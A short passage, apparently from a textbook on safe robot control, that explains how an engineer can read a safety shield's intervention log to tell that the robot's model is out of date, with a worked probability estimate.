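| The position sensor | the comparison with marked points, and a test of the shield on the robot |

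The engineer can use the shield's log to detect that the model is out of date. In the example, the shield should intervene about once in 2,000 cycles. If slips were still that rare, the probability of five or more interventions in 2,000 cycles would be only about 0.4 per cent, so an engineer who sees that many should stop the robot and find out why the gripper is reaching (2,2) so often.
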